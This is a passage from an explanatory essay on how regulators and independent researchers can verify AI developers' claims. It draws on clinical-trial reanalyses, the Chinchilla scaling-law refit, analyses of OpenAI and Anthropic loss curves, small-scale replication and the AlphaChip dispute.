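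The European Union has stronger powers. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand the technical documents that developers of general-purpose models must keep, along with any other information it needs to judge whether they have complied. For models above the compute threshold, the documents must describe the training method, where the data came from and how much compute the developer used. If the documents aren't enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the source code. The Act also provides for a panel of independent experts who can alert the Commission to risks, and Stan reports that Europe appointed 60 experts in June.

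Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying false or incomplete information. A fine of that size gives a developer good reason to answer truthfully if someone can discover a false answer. But the Act doesn't require developers to publish hashes during a run or keep their checkpoints, so the Commission may ask for records that no longer exist and get a summary written after the request. It would learn more if developers had to deposit dated records during the run.

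## Reanalysing the data and repeating the work at smaller scale

A regulator or reviewer who obtains a developer's records still has to analyse them, and may reach a different conclusion from the developer's. Researchers have reanalysed enough clinical trials to give some idea of how often this happens in medicine.

### How often a second analysis disagrees

*Reanalyses of Randomized Clinical Trial Data* (Ebrahim et al., 2014) found 37 published reanalyses in the medical literature. Thirteen (35 per cent) reached a different conclusion from the original paper about which patients doctors should treat. Nine implied treating more patients, one implied treating fewer, and three implied treating different ones.

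Only five of the 37 reanalyses had entirely independent authors. The rest involved at least one of the original researchers, who may have been looking for new uses for their own treatment. Journals also have little reason to print a reanalysis that confirms an old result. The 35 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how often an ordinary trial is wrong.

Naudet and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by starting with trials instead of reanalyses. They chose 37 trials from *The BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine*, which both require authors to share their data, and got usable data for 17. They fully reproduced the main results of 14. Two others contained errors that did not change the conclusion, and the remaining paper described its methods too vaguely for anyone to repeat the analysis.

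Siebert and colleagues found even closer agreement among trials behind new European drug approvals. They asked for data from 62 trials and obtained it for ten. The original conclusions held for all 23 primary outcomes in those ten trials, and they counted the other 52 trials as not reproducible. Sponsors may be more willing to share data from trials they are confident about, so the ten successes are weak evidence about the other 52.

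Few people reanalyse clinical trial data even when it is available. Siebert and colleagues identified 88 publications based on data from three sharing platforms, which held data from about 8,000 trials in 2019. Only three of the publications were reanalyses. One matched the original result, one suggested that the original had overestimated the benefit, and the third reversed the findings of Study 329.

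### Study 329

In Study 329, run in the 1990s, a company that later became part of GlaxoSmithKline tested its antidepressant paroxetine against a placebo and an older drug in 275 adolescents with major depression. Paroxetine did not significantly beat the placebo on either primary outcome in the protocol, but the 2001 paper emphasised other measures and called the drug "generally well tolerated and effective".

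*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury et al., 2015) reanalysed the patient data using the trial's protocol. Scores on a standard depression scale had fallen by 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 with the placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. The reanalysis also found more suicidal thoughts and behaviour among patients on paroxetine than the 2001 paper had reported.

Some of those events were hard to find because the original team had recorded them under vague labels such as "emotional lability". The reanalysts had to read the forms that doctors had filled in for each patient, and they managed to examine only about a third of them. Vague labels in a training log could hide problems in the same way. If an engineer records a change of data as "routine restart", a reviewer will find it by comparing the batches before and after the restart, but not by counting the labels.

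### Two teams with the same patients

Two competent teams can also disagree when nobody has hidden anything. In 2011, the medical device company Medtronic agreed to release its data on rhBMP-2, a protein surgeons use to fuse bones in the spine. Critics had said that earlier papers understated its risks, including cancer. The YODA Project at Yale gave the same data, covering 17 trials and 2,091 patients, to teams at the University of York and Oregon Health & Science University. The teams worked on the same questions and timetable without communicating.

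Low, Ross and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of two independent systematic reviews of trials*, compared the results. The York team had combined patients from every type of operation, while the Oregon team had analysed each type separately:

| Outcome | York | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Successful fusion at 24 months, relative to standard treatment | 1.14 (1.03–1.25) | 1.05 (0.88–1.24) for one operation, 1.16 (0.96–1.41) for another |
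| Cancer at 24 months | Not reported | 3.45 (1.98–6.00) |
| Cancer at 48 months | 1.98 (0.86–4.54) | 1.82 (0.84–3.95) |

A value of 1 means no difference, and the brackets give the 95 per cent confidence interval. York's interval for fusion excludes 1, so the team reported a benefit. Oregon's estimates are similar, but each rests on fewer patients, so the intervals are wider and include 1, and the team reported no benefit. The teams also roughly agreed about cancer at 48 months, but only Oregon reported the alarming 24-month figure.

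York concluded that the protein made fusion more likely but reduced pain too little to matter to patients. Oregon found "no proven clinical advantage". Low and colleagues, who included a member of each team, considered both approaches defensible.

A single team could have published either conclusion, and readers would not have known how much the result depended on the team's choices. Reviewers of AI companies face the same difficulty. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence in its November assessment of Anthropic had several plausible interpretations. For an important claim, it would be worth paying a second team to analyse the same records without seeing the first team's work.

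### Fixing the plan for a reanalysis

A reanalyst is as free to choose a convenient method as the original researcher was. With two definitions of the outcome, three ways of treating missing patients and four sets of statistical adjustments, a reanalyst can choose among 24 analyses. The reanalyst may also have the opposite motive, because exposing an error in a famous trial attracts more attention than confirming its result. At least two members of the team that reanalysed Study 329 had worked for lawyers who were suing makers of antidepressants, as their paper disclosed. That doesn't make their analysis wrong, but it is a good reason to want a plan that they could not adjust to fit the result.

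Siebert and colleagues reduced this freedom by dividing the work. One researcher collected the data and protocol for each trial. A second publicly recorded an analysis plan and did the analysis without seeing the published results. The first researcher and a third then compared the new results with the published ones.

Their procedure still favoured agreement. The analyst could see the sponsor's statistical plan and correct any departures from it if the conclusions differed, but nobody looked for mistakes that might have produced a match by accident. A reviewer of training records should recheck the work in the same way whether or not the conclusions match.

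From 2005 to 2013, if only a company's own statisticians had analysed an industry-sponsored trial, the medical journal *JAMA* required an academic statistician to repeat the analysis from the raw data before publication. Wager and colleagues (2010) found that *JAMA* published fewer industry-funded trials after introducing the rule. Sponsors could submit their trials to other journals instead. A similar rule for AI developers would work better if a regulator imposed it in a market they could not easily leave.

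### Refitting the Chinchilla law

One of the best-known reanalyses in AI required no access to the developer's records. It re-examined *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind that changed how developers plan large runs. The team trained more than 400 models to find out how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text. They used the results to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

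They estimated the best division in three ways. The third method fitted this formula, a scaling law, to the losses of their models:

loss = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*^*α* + *B* ÷ *D*^*β*

*N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of text grows.

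The third method disagreed with the other two. In 2024, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to find out why, in *Chinchilla Scaling*. The original team had not published its data, but the paper contained a chart with a dot for each run. The position of each dot gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss. The Epoch team extracted these values from the image file, recovered about 240 usable runs, and fitted the formula again:

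| | Original fit | Epoch AI's refit |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| *A* | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| *B* | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| *α* | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| *β* | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Predicted loss for Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Best size for Chinchilla's compute | about 40 billion weights | about 72 billion weights |
| Tokens per weight at that size | about 60 | about 18 |

The two fits predict almost the same loss for Chinchilla but differ widely on the best model to train. The refit agrees with the original paper's other two methods and with the 20 tokens per weight that DeepMind used.

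The original fit also had suspiciously narrow confidence intervals. The Epoch team calculated that intervals that narrow would have required more than 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500.

Borgeaud accepted the correction and explained the cause. The fitting program adjusts the constants repeatedly until the total error has almost stopped falling. The team had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. This made each improvement look hundreds of times smaller, so the program stopped too early.

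Replaying the training steps could not have found this mistake, because the runs were genuine and the error arose afterwards, in a calculation that takes seconds on a laptop. The refit was limited too, because losses read from the chart's colours are only approximate and the chart did not contain every run. A table of a few hundred rows would have made the check easier and more precise.

### A reanalysis with public data

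METR publishes much of the data behind its estimates of AI models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. ErnestScribbler (2026) questioned how METR measures the human times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. METR averages the times of people's successful attempts at each task and treats the result as exact, although some tasks had only a few attempts and others had no successful ones.

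ErnestScribbler included this uncertainty and repeated the analysis in several ways. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A reader can therefore rely more on METR's estimate of the pace of progress than on its estimate of any one model's time horizon. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which could bias the results, and has asked METR for the data. AI wrote nearly all the code for the reanalysis, which suggests that a lack of labour will hinder this kind of work less than it has in medicine.

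### OpenAI's loss curve

Outsiders had much less to work with when OpenAI published the pretraining losses of 13 models in November 2026. The company measured the losses on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the figures would help competitors but thought that shared safety measures were more urgent. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based partly on perplexity, which is *e* to the power of the loss.

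In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2 per cent a year in the first period and about 17 per cent a year in the second.

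Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's estimates of the size of the change range from four to ten times, depending on how one fits the lines. One would expect such a wide range with only a few models after the break.

The cause of the steep line is also disputed. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then caught up by applying two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the line may soon flatten. gw criticises METR for leaving this explanation out.

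Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, gives gw some support. Techkoll reports that METR also sees Anthropic's loss falling faster in 2026, but that the change is less distinct than in OpenAI's curve, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

The break could also come partly from the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens after GPT-4, and that the published figures may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but points out that OpenAI admits it has only a small amount of held-out text.

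Cotra and Denain discuss what further data would help to interpret the curve. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same losses plotted against training compute, which would be the most useful addition. If the recent models lie on the old trend, OpenAI simply trained larger ones, but if they lie below it, the company's methods or data improved. Error margins and the number of tokens in the test set would also help. OpenAI could publish all of these in one small table, though competitors would learn more from the compute figures than from the losses.

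Another puzzle is that two broad measures of AI capability, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no break at the same date. According to Techkoll, three METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models also differ in how well they use long written answers, so test scores can rise even when the loss barely changes. METR describes this as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note.

Some objections to OpenAI's measure can be tested on models with public weights, including the objection that loss on code is misleading because recent models train on more code. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* measured the losses of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models on web text, code and miscellaneous text, all written after the models' training data ended. Losses on the three kinds of text correlated strongly, so the choice of text probably matters less than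 critics feared.

Ivanov also found that models with the same pretraining loss still gained 6.9 points a year on Epoch's capability index, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models. Much of the progress therefore doesn't show up in pretraining loss, at least among these models. Ivanov cautions that the result may not apply to the leading closed models.

### Why Anthropic's losses are on a different scale

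Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's loss curves are comparable, because each company measured loss on its own text and in its own units. The units differ because the companies split text into tokens differently. According to Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, so each token carries less information and is easier to predict.

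Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 words equally well, with a total loss of 1,200:

| | Tokens | Loss per token |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1,300 | 0.92 |
| Model B | 1,700 | 0.71 |

The two models are equally good, but Model B looks much better. This apparent difference could matter under a shared limit. Pachocki expects major new capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, and Model B appears to have nearly reached that range.

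Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens puts the companies' results in the same units. The companies would still need to test on the same text, since some text is easier to predict than other text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could build a shared test set fairly easily. The third party would have to keep the text secret, since a company that trained on it would get an artificially low loss.

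A legal limit on loss would instead tempt developers to make their models look worse. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It would be just as useful, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any token containing a Z. Auditors would notice that trick, but they would have to read the training code and data to find subtler ones.

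### Predicting a large run from small ones

A checker with some computing power can go beyond reanalysis and repeat the work at a smaller scale. The checker trains a series of small models by the developer's method, fits a trend to their losses, extends the trend to the large run, and compares the prediction with the loss the developer reported. Here is an invented example in which the loss approaches a floor of 1.70, and the part above the floor shrinks by a fifth with every tenfold increase in compute:

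| Training compute | Loss | Part above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.70 | 1.00 |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 2.50 | 0.80 |
| 10²² FLOP | 2.34 | 0.64 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (predicted) | 2.03 | 0.33 |

The three small runs together need about a thousandth of the large run's compute. They would cost about $16,000 at $2 per H100-hour and 40 per cent utilization. If the developer reported a loss of 1.80, the checker would have good reason to ask whether the developer had used a better method or much more compute than it described, or training data that contained the test text.

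The check is much less sensitive to false claims about compute. If the developer had secretly used three times the compute it claimed, the predicted loss would fall only from 2.03 to 1.99, a difference that a slightly better dataset could also produce. The prediction also depends on the assumed floor. A checker who fitted a trend with no floor to the same three runs would predict a loss of about 1.89.

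Developers already use predictions from smaller models to plan their own runs. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) states that the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The company also recorded a prediction of GPT-4's score on a coding test before training ended.

Before the Llama 3.1 405B run, Meta trained small models with up to 10²² FLOP. Extrapolating from these, it estimated that the best model for 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have 402 billion weights and train on 16.55 trillion tokens. The model Meta then built was close to this, but that does not confirm the estimate, because Meta used the estimate to plan the run. Meta also forecast the model's score on a science test, which could be checked against the actual result. The forecast was slightly too low.

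Outsiders would learn more from these forecasts if developers published a hash of them before the large run. A checker with access to the data and code could then repeat a few of the small runs and see whether they show the same trend.

### When small runs mislead

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, working with OpenAI, used small training runs to advise developers on how to spend a larger compute budget. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues later recommended increasing both by a factor of about 3.2. After three tenfold increases in compute, Kaplan's rule gives a model about five times as large as Hoffmann's.

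Porian and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the older result and traced the disagreement to three details. Kaplan's team had left the network's last layer out of its compute count, raised the learning rate too slowly at the start of its smallest runs, and not adjusted the optimizer's settings for each model size. Each detail affected small models more than large ones, which skewed the trend. The runs were genuine, but repeating them with the same settings would have reproduced the mistake.

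Test scores are harder to extrapolate than loss, because a score can stay near zero until a model is good enough to complete a whole task. Trends in scores can also reverse. The GPT-4 report describes a test called hindsight neglect, in which a model must judge a past bet by its odds instead of its outcome. Larger models had been doing worse on it, but GPT-4 answered almost every question correctly.

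Small runs also give imperfect evidence about causes. *DataDecide* (Magnusson and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, trained models on 25 datasets. In about 80 per cent of comparisons between two datasets, the one that produced the better model at 150 million weights also did so at 1 billion. That is useful for choosing what to test next, but a developer would want higher accuracy before spending $100 million. The step from 1 billion weights to 405 billion is also far larger than the one in this study.

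Failures that depend on size may not appear in small runs. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so a checker would also need separate small experiments for that stage.

### The AlphaChip dispute

A developer can dismiss almost any failed small-scale replication by saying it was too small. That objection is central to a long argument about AlphaChip, Google's system for designing computer chips.

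In 2021, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a system trained by reinforcement learning could arrange the large components of a chip in under six hours. They wrote that its layouts matched or beat those of human engineers, and that Google had used it for its own AI chips. Those chip designs were secret, so outsiders could not repeat the main experiment. Google released code in 2022.

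Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the missing parts and tested the method on public chip designs. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), they found that older methods usually did better. These included a commercial tool from Cadence and simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes and gradually becomes stricter about which ones it keeps. An internal Google team had reached similar conclusions, but Google said the team's paper did not meet its standards for publication.

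Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the San Diego group had not tested the *Nature* method. The *Nature* system had been pre-trained on 20 other chip blocks, whereas the San Diego version had not been pre-trained. The group had also used 26 processes instead of 512 to gather training experience, had used 8 GPUs instead of 16, and had stopped some training too early. Its test designs used older manufacturing technology than Google's chips did.

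These objections are serious because learning from earlier chips was the main idea of the *Nature* paper, and a system that improves with practice will do worse without it. Google's team added that its public code had supported this practice stage from the start, so the critics could have trained the system on other designs.

The critics reasonably pointed out that Google had released neither a trained model nor the 20 chip blocks when the San Diego group did its work, and that Google's own public example trained the system from scratch. They also raised a problem that more compute would not solve. Google's paper had not made clear that its method received starting positions from a commercial design tool, and the San Diego group found that results got worse without them. Google's team answered that it used those positions only to group small components, and that its own tests showed no benefit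 from them.

Both sides had interests at stake. Igor Markov, one of the most persistent critics, worked for Synopsys, which sells chip design software, while the Google authors were defending their best-known work. *Nature* added a warning to the paper in 2023, then removed it after an investigation and published an addendum in 2024. Google released a trained model at about the same time and said it had used AlphaChip in several generations of its chips. That makes it hard to believe that the method doesn't work at all, but it doesn't show that the method is better than commercial tools.

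The San Diego results are good evidence that the method does poorly without pre-training and with limited compute, but weaker evidence about the full system. A fair test would run the full system and the best commercial tools on the same public designs, with the same time limit, and have someone independent of both sides measure the finished layouts.

The two sides might have avoided much of this argument if the original paper had stated the smallest experiment in which its claim should hold. For example, it could have specified practice on at least 20 chip blocks, 512 processes gathering experience, and a minimum margin over a named commercial tool. A test at that scale that fell short of the margin would have counted against the claim, and Google could fairly have rejected a smaller test.

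The developer of a large language model could do the same for a new training method by publishing the expected gain at several scales, such as 1 per cent at 10²¹ FLOP, 2 per cent at 10²² and 3 per cent at 10²³. Outsiders could afford to test the first two. If a developer says its method helps only above 10²⁵ FLOP, no small experiment can refute the claim, so the developer should have to supply the comparison runs.
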